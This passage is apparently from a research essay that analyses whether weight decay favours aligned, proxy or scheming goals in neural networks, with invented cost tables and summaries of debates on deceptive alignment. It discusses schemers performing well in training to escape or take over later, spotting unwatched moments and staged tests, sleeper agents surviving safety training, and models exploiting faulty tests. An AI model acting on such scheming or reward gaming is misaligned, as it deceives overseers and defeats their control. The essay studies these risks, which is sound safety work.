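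That reason could be how much the network already uses a feature. A goal could read the coding assistant's well-used feature for passing tests at a weight-norm cost of 0.10. A hydrogen maximiser needs an estimate of how much hydrogen there will be in the long run if it takes a certain action. The network surely has a well-used feature for the word "hydrogen", but that feature doesn't provide this estimate, and hardly any text prediction depends on the estimate. If a feature for it exists with G = 0.1, the cost of reading it is 1.81. If not, the network has to build one, at a cost of at least 2 and possibly much more if the calculation takes several steps.

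Some evidence from language models suggests that common concepts are easier to read. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear function that approximates how the model gets from one item to the other. They then tested how often they could use this function to change the model's answer, for example to make it predict that Miles Davis played the guitar. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the two items appeared together in the training text. For a model with 7 billion weights, the rate was consistently above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. For a model with 1 billion weights, the threshold was about 4,000 times.

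These correlations concern factual relations rather than goals, but they suggest that a later part of the network can often read a frequently mentioned concept with a single layer of weights, while a rare concept may need new units. Importance may have a similar effect to frequency. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, 2024) found that the features that mattered most to an image classifier's decisions became accessible at earlier layers as training went on. A concept that is complicated at first can therefore become easy for most of the network to read.

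Carlsmith points out that prominence doesn't favour schemers in particular. The developers' goal and the reward are especially prominent in training, so they should benefit as well.

Aiming at hydrogen could still require little additional weight norm if the network has general machinery for pursuing whatever target it receives, and a model that follows instructions may well have something like this. Training could then add a constant vector representing hydrogen to the machinery's input. This would increase the squared weight norm by roughly the vector's squared length, which might be no greater for hydrogen than for good code. The more a model works this way, the less the weight norm needed for a goal depends on how the model already uses the concept.

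### When no single feature matches the goal

A model can only repurpose a feature it already has, and it may not have one for what the developers intend. Hubinger lists things a pointer might pick out instead, such as whatever a certain computer contains, whatever a certain human says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. A network could easily have features for all of these and none for the intention behind them. If the goal has to combine 20 features, each with G = 10 and a gain of 1, its weight-norm cost is about 2, the same as that of a new unit.

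Even if the right feature exists, it may be very similar to a wrong one. Suppose the network represents what the developers intend and what they would approve of as two directions with a cosine similarity of c. A readout that responds to the first but not the second needs 1/(1 − c²) times as much squared weight as one that can respond to both. The factor is 5.3 when c is 0.9 and 50 when c is 0.99, so a readout that would otherwise need a squared weight of 0.10 needs 0.53 or 5.0. The goal then takes more weight because the network has to distinguish it from something similar, which has little to do with how complicated the goal is.

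A schemer also needs a target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a model's target as a "camera" that it watches, and a paperclip maximiser needs one that counts paperclips. Hubinger and his co-authors conclude that the relative complexity of the cameras probably determines how likely deceptive alignment is in predictive models. In terms of weight norm, the question is whether the network already has a well-used feature for the long-run number of paperclips.

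### Recognising a concept and acting on it

A network can recognise a concept without acting on it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small chat model about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly using the model's activations. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. When the researchers added the difference between the two groups' average activations, the model refused less often. That difference was almost at right angles to the direction that promotes refusals.

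For a simpler behaviour, a single direction both showed whether the model was about to put its output in a code block and, when added to the activations, stopped it from doing so. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a similar division among the features of sparse autoencoders. Features that recognise a concept in the input were relatively ineffective for steering, while features that promote related words in the output worked much better.

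Failed steering shows that the model does not currently act on the concept. This weakens the idea that any concept in the world model is ready for use as a goal, but it is weaker evidence about the norm cost of making it one. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only work through connections the network already has, while training can add new ones. For example, if some unit already leads to refusals, training only needs to connect the feature for invented things to that unit, at the usual norm cost.

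Successful steering is also a poor guide to how much weight norm a goal needs. In the networks with an easy and a hard feature, a smaller push flipped the answer for the hard one because its signal was weaker, but reading a weaker signal takes larger weights. On the other hand, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked best for concepts that were linearly accessible to the model's output layer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concept families. The model already has a useful connection for concepts like these.

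The direction that recognises a concept most accurately can also take more weight norm to read. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The range ran from the plain difference between average activations, for example for true and false answers, to directions adjusted to avoid variation unrelated to the concept. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for recognition was.

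Let Δ be the plain difference. The smallest reader that responds to it with a strength of 1 points along Δ and has a squared norm of 1/‖Δ‖². A reader tilted away from Δ by an angle φ needs

1 / (‖Δ‖² cos²φ)

which is four times as much at 60 degrees. Weight decay therefore pushes a goal towards the plain difference, where the reader also picks up anything else that varies in that direction. A goal of telling the truth might then have a small norm cost but also respond to answers that merely sound true.

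## Which costs least: an aligned goal, a proxy goal or a scheming goal?

None of the three kinds of goal always has the lowest weight-norm cost. An aligned goal can add more or less norm than a proxy goal, depending on which concept the network already uses more. A scheming goal can also add little norm, but it may need extra circuits that the other two don't.

The norm cost of any goal has up to four parts:

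- reading the goal's concept in one place
- reading it in every other place that the goal must influence directly
- any circuits for reasoning that other goals would not require
- any condition on the behaviour, such as "only when unobserved"

The formula for a new reader covers the first two parts. If m places each read a feature with a gain of 1, its use rises from G to √(G² + m), and the cost is

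2(√(G² + m) − G)

This is close to m/G when G is large.

### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose the coding assistant's goal must influence nine places, such as the choice of the next function and the decision to run the tests. An aligned goal reads a feature for what the user asked for, with G = 10. A proxy goal reads a feature for whether the tests pass, with G = 20. A scheming goal reads a feature for the long-run number of paperclips, which the network has hardly used so far, with G = 1. However, this goal only needs to reach the planner, the part of the network that works out which actions serve a goal. All these numbers are invented, and all gains are 1:

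| | Aligned | Proxy | Scheming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing use (G) | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Places that read the concept (m) | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of the first reading | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Cost of the other readings | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Extra reasoning and condition | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.83 + extras |

The proxy goal costs least. The scheming goal costs less than the aligned one only if its extras add less than about 0.05.

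The aligned and proxy goals both influence nine places, so which has the lower weight-norm cost depends only on how much the model already uses each concept. If the aligned concept's G were 40 instead of 10, the aligned goal's cost would be 0.22, the lowest of the three.

The aligned and proxy goals could also have the scheming goal's small m. If the planner can work out from a desire for paperclips that it should write good code, it can presumably do the same from a desire to do what the user asked. When only the planner reads the goal, the norm is 0.05 for the proxy goal, 0.10 for the aligned goal and still 0.83 for the scheming goal. When all three goals take the same route, the one with the most heavily used concept has the smallest norm.

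### Why norm might favour schemers

Paperclips were an arbitrary choice, and a schemer could have whichever long-term goal has the lowest weight-norm cost. Suppose the most heavily used concept that could serve as a long-term goal has G = 50. Reading it in the planner has a weight-norm cost of 0.02, which is lower than the cost of either the aligned goal or the proxy.

This advantage is limited because no goal can have a negative weight-norm cost. If the aligned goal costs 0.10, a scheming goal can save at most 0.10, however many long-term goals there are to choose from. At λ = 0.0001, that saving lowers the training objective by at most 0.00001.

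Hubinger argues that schemers can count as simpler than aligned models even if every particular scheming goal takes more bits to write out in full. He makes this argument in his comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), an essay that criticises the case for expecting schemers. He measures simplicity by the number of bits that training has to determine. A schemer's goal only has to be long-term, so training can leave all its other details to chance.

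This reduction doesn't apply to the squared norm. A network can't leave the details of its goal unspecified, because every weight has some value and the squared norm includes the square of that value. If a model's goal happens to be making paperclips, the full 0.83 counts toward its squared norm, even though a goal of making staples would have worked just as well in training.

Making a goal long-term may also take more than a single reading. In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk points out that the world model and the planner must already be able to handle the long term. Some proxies, such as starting to wrap up the work and present it to the user, also make sense only near the end of a task, and it is unclear what their long-term versions would be.

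### Norm does not charge for running time

A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal, which takes time. Hubinger considers speed the only way in which schemers clearly do worse than aligned models, but he doubts that a preference for speed could prevent scheming. In his example of translation models, the smallest networks that fitted the training data were the worst at translating new text, so developers have good reason to build larger ones.

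Carlsmith gives a rough estimate of how much time the extra reasoning takes. If a model can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and uses ten of them to decide to perform well, the decision takes up 0.1% of the available steps. He estimated earlier that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the savings from a simpler goal, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

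The squared norm changes this comparison because it includes each weight once, however often the network uses it. A language model that writes out its reasoning reuses the same weights for every word. If a planning circuit has a squared norm of 4, it contributes 4 whether the model reasons for ten words or ten thousand. So a scheming model that reasons in writing could reach its decision again in every task without increasing its norm.

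Silent reasoning, however, can't reuse the same weights for successive steps within a word, because a standard transformer passes the signal through each layer once per word and each layer has its own weights. Ten copies of that planning circuit in ten successive layers would have a total squared norm of 40. A schemer avoids this extra norm only if its layers already contain the steps it needs, for example because the model uses them to plan ordinary code.

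Running time can still put schemers at a disadvantage by raising the error. If a model has a limited number of words in which to solve a problem and uses some of them to think about paperclips, it may solve fewer problems. That would increase L(θ) rather than λ‖θ‖², so the disadvantage would remain even if developers turned weight decay off.

### Does a schemer avoid storing the training objective?

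Hubinger also argues that schemers are simpler because they can store less in their weights. An aligned model has to store what its developers want in its weights, while a schemer can work it out at run time and represent it only in its activations.

Kirk objects that a schemer also has to represent the training objective, because its planner needs a representation of what training rewards in order to plan for a high reward. If this representation is part of the world model, an aligned model can have it too, and its goal can refer to it. If it isn't, the schemer has to add it. Either way, Kirk argues, the schemer's goal is probably no simpler than an aligned model's.

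The answer depends on how much the world model already stores. A minimal world model might contain little more than the laws of physics and derive everything else when needed. It would have no stored feature for the developers' intentions, so an aligned goal would need a long specification. Language models store far more. They learn from text written by people, and predicting that text is easier with a feature for what a person wants.

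Even if a model works out the objective at run time, the result has to appear in its activations before the planner can use it, and an aligned goal could read it there. Suppose a few layers compute "what the developers want here" and write it to the residual stream at the size of a feature with G = 10. Reading that feature takes a squared weight of about 0.10, whether the model treats it as its final aim or as a means to more paperclips. The schemer also needs additional weight norm for its paperclip goal.

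Working out the developers' wishes at run time favours schemers only if the planner can use those wishes as a means but not as a final goal. For example, the planner might accept final goals only from one layer but work out the developers' wishes in a later one. The aligned model would then need a stored copy of those wishes or some way to send them back to the earlier layer, while the schemer would need neither.

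When the reward is faulty, what training rewards differs from what the developers want. A schemer needs to work out what training rewards in order to do well in training. A model that makes this its final aim has a proxy goal, so reusing the concept as a goal may lead more easily to a proxy goal that adds little weight norm than to an aligned goal that does.

### What scheming adds to the bill

A schemer must write code as good as an aligned model's, so its planner must influence all nine places at full strength. The earlier ranking assumed it already does. Suppose instead that the planner's output reaches each place with a gain of 0.5 and goes nowhere else. Its existing use is then 1.5, and doubling every gain to 1 raises this to 3. The cost of the planner's output therefore rises from 3 to 6, and the scheming goal's total becomes 3.83.

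An aligned goal that works through this planner would have the same problem, but all nine places can instead read what the user asked for directly, using 0.88 of norm. A direct reading of the long-run number of paperclips would be useless in most of these places, because it doesn't indicate which function to write next. A schemer could also acquire direct readings of what the user asked for, as habits that serve its long-term goal. But those habits would produce the good code by themselves, so the long-term goal would take up 0.83 of norm without contributing anything in training.

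Carlsmith thinks the decision to perform well is a fairly easy part of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. The schemer may also undermine its developers in the meantime, for instance by inserting hidden weaknesses in its code, but it doesn't have to. Checking whether the time has come to escape or take over could be hard, though, especially if developers regularly stage fake opportunities. He compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into attempting one.

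A separate circuit for this check could easily cost more than the goal. For example, a unit might become active only when two features are both present, such as "this would produce paperclips" and "nobody is watching". If each feature has G = 10, reading both takes a squared weight of 0.2. The formula for a dedicated circuit then gives the unit a cost of 2√0.2, or about 0.89, if it influences one place and weight decay doesn't apply to its threshold.

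If "nobody is watching" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "this is a test in which nobody seems to be watching", reading the first without responding to the second takes about ten times as much squared weight, and the unit's cost rises to about 2.1. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. A new unit that turns a difference of 0.1 in a cue into a difference of 1 in behaviour needs a gain of 10 and has a cost of 20.

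These figures apply only to special-purpose circuits. A capable planner that weighs the likely results of every action might notice a good opportunity the same way it notices a bug, in which case the condition adds nothing to the norm. The experiments with bad medical advice don't settle this. Their narrow solution needed a larger norm than the general one, but its condition had to work during training. A schemer can perform perfectly in training without any check for opportunities, so the schemer with the smallest norm would have no separate circuit for one.

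### What if there is no separate goal?

Belrose and Pope argue that models learn many habits that different contexts activate, and that a goal is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. They therefore reject the idea that a trained model must contain a goal with a weight-norm cost. They also doubt that training would produce a general engine for achieving goals with a separate "goal slot". They argue that this design is inefficient because it has to retain information irrelevant to the current goal in case it is needed for another.

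In the ledger with invented numbers, planning took 400 units of squared norm. If an assistant had to do only one thing, nine direct readings totalling 0.88 units could replace the planner, and a scheming goal would then have no planner to connect to. But developers train assistants on many different tasks and instructions. A general planner could use less norm than a separate set of habits for every task, and the model would then have that planner whatever its final goal was.

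Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit internal objective may be of little use for predicting what a system does. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With a very thorough search, the system would find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than plots against the hospital's patients or lawyers. The classifier's squared norm would then be a poor guide to the weight-norm cost of any goal that describes the system's behaviour.

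In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger acknowledges that his division of a model into three parts isn't realistic, but defends it as a simple mathematical model that helps avoid reasoning mistakes. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals can be real causes of behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and has worked out that the flight will take him. He agrees that if models have goals only in a much weaker sense, scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis. Another commenter notes that evolution shaped whole organisms at once and still produced highly modular ones, so training a whole network at once could still produce separate parts.

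Comparing two models' squared norms doesn't require a goal slot, since each norm adds up the squares of all the model's weights. The comparison works for bundles of habits as well as for planners. Belrose and Pope's objection casts doubt only on the shortcut of estimating the difference in norms from a model's existing use of a single concept.

### Mixed goals

If a goal is diffuse, the model with the smallest norm may not fit any of the three categories. Suppose the aligned and proxy concepts recommend the same actions throughout training. The smallest-norm way to influence the nine places is then to read both concepts, with gains proportional to their existing use. The aligned concept supplies a third of the signal and the proxy two thirds, for a total weight-norm cost of 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the proxy alone and 0.88 for the aligned goal alone.

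Both the aligned goal and the proxy would usually lead such a model to write good code. If a faulty test passed only incorrect code, the two goals would conflict, and the proxy would have twice as much influence as the aligned goal.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls this kind of mixture a kludge and distinguishes two ways in which one of its motivations can be limited. A model might always want to pass faulty tests, though this affects its behaviour only when there are faulty tests. This needs no condition, because the relevant feature is inactive the rest of the time. Alternatively, a model might have a motivation only in certain contexts. For example, it might want to exploit flawed rewards when it writes code but not when it chats. This may need a condition, which would add to the weight norm.

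The essay also suggests that a small set of unintended motivations could make up the difference where the intended goal earns less than the highest reward. Adding the proxy to an otherwise aligned goal, with a gain of 0.2 in all nine places, raises the weight-norm cost by only 0.02. A mostly aligned model with a slight tendency to pursue test results can therefore fit a slightly faulty reward with very little extra norm.

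A scheming goal, such as making paperclips, is harder to mix with others. Good performance leads to more paperclips only if the model later uses its influence to make them. If paperclips were 3% of the model's goal, it would make few of them after deployment, so that part of the goal would give it little reason to perform well. Aligned and proxy concepts don't depend on the model's future behaviour in this way, so each can supply a small share of the signal.

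Scheming could still be diffuse in other respects. According to the same essay, Claude 3 Opus has schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid long-run harm in others. The model might always have both values, or it might have a different goal in each context.

Carlsmith speculatively suggests a further reason why a mixture of habits might beat scheming. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he wants money to make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the one who loves the work, because he is more likely to develop a feel for bricks. By analogy, a model whose habits and tastes all concern good code might write better code than an equally capable schemer. This advantage would come from how well the model's habits fit the task, and it would grow as the line between a model's goals and its skills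 becomes less clear.

### Would weight decay change a schemer's goal?

Once a model is scheming, many long-term goals lead to the same behaviour in training. Hubinger infers that training then puts no pressure on the goal to change, except through regularisation such as weight decay. Some participants in AI safety forums argue from this exception that if a desire for staples requires a smaller weight norm than a desire for paperclips, weight decay should slowly turn the desire for paperclips into one for staples. Dropping the long-term goal and making good performance the final aim might reduce the norm further, in which case long enough training would turn a schemer into a model that simply does what training rewards.

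Musat's addition example showed that small networks drift in this way. The network ended up weighting all the inputs equally, which suggests that goals would drift towards mixtures rather than towards the single goal with the lowest weight norm.

Suppose paperclips have G = 1 and staples have G = 2, and the planner adds up its readings of both. A goal of paperclips alone has a weight-norm cost of 0.83 and staples alone 0.47, but a mixture of one third paperclips and two thirds staples has a cost of 0.32. If the planner can also read the aligned concept, with G = 10, and the proxy, with G = 20, the mixture with the lowest cost is 61% proxy, 30% aligned and 9% scheming. The scheming part would probably shrink further, since it gives the model less and less reason to perform well. In this example, the schemer ends up mainly with a proxy goal.

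Such drift takes a long time to begin. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) finds that, when the weight decay λ is weak, the drift begins at a time of about 1/λ, or roughly 1/(ηλ) training steps for a learning rate η. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, this is about 33,000 steps, which is realistic for a long training run. With the same weight decay and the learning rate of 0.00001 from the short fine-tuning runs described earlier, it would be a million steps, but those runs last only about 300.

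Critics reply that the drift is far from obvious even in a long training run. A reference to the training objective could require a larger weight norm than a very simple long-term goal, in which case the schemer would keep the simple goal. There may also be no path between the two goals along which every intermediate model performs equally well. And if the planner always picks the best plan, halving the strength of the paperclip goal doesn't change which plan is best. Weight decay could then weaken the goal for a long time before the error rose and training began to strengthen a replacement.

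Drift could also work by removing parts that training never uses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that a schemer that only ever has to earn reward might become a model that wants reward, because its other tendencies fade. Carlsmith describes a similar route, in which a model might save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out again for each task. Training could then entrench that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. With the invented numbers, this would save 0.83.

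If a weight has no effect on the training error, weight decay shrinks it to about 37% of its original value after 1/(ηλ) steps, and its square to about 14%. This would erode a circuit dedicated to spotting opportunities to take over, but not a planner that the model uses for every task.

The closest experimental evidence comes from work on sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave when their input contains a trigger. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger reports that further safety training removed the deceptive behaviour from small models but not from large ones. He takes this as strong evidence that training does not simply regularise deception away. A critic objects that the researchers trained the behaviour in directly, so the result may not apply to deception that a model develops by itself as a means to another goal. Hubinger concedes that it might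 have been too strong to say that the results "disprove" the opposing view.

If drift is real, it could undermine the motive for scheming. Carlsmith points out that a model gains little by performing well to protect its goal if training will change that goal anyway. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger replies that the model might decide to perform well in case its goal turns out to be the simplest. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it can tell that its goal is not the simplest.

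An aligned goal could drift too. Moving from the aligned goal to the mixture with the proxy reduces the weight-norm cost by 0.58, from 0.88 to 0.30, which at λ = 0.0001 lowers the training objective by 0.000058. Developers can block this drift with examples in which the tests pass but the user doesn't get what they asked for, if the reward favours the user. The examples only have to raise the mixture's average error by more than 0.000058. Developers can't block drift to a scheming goal this way, because a successful schemer would give the right answer to every example.
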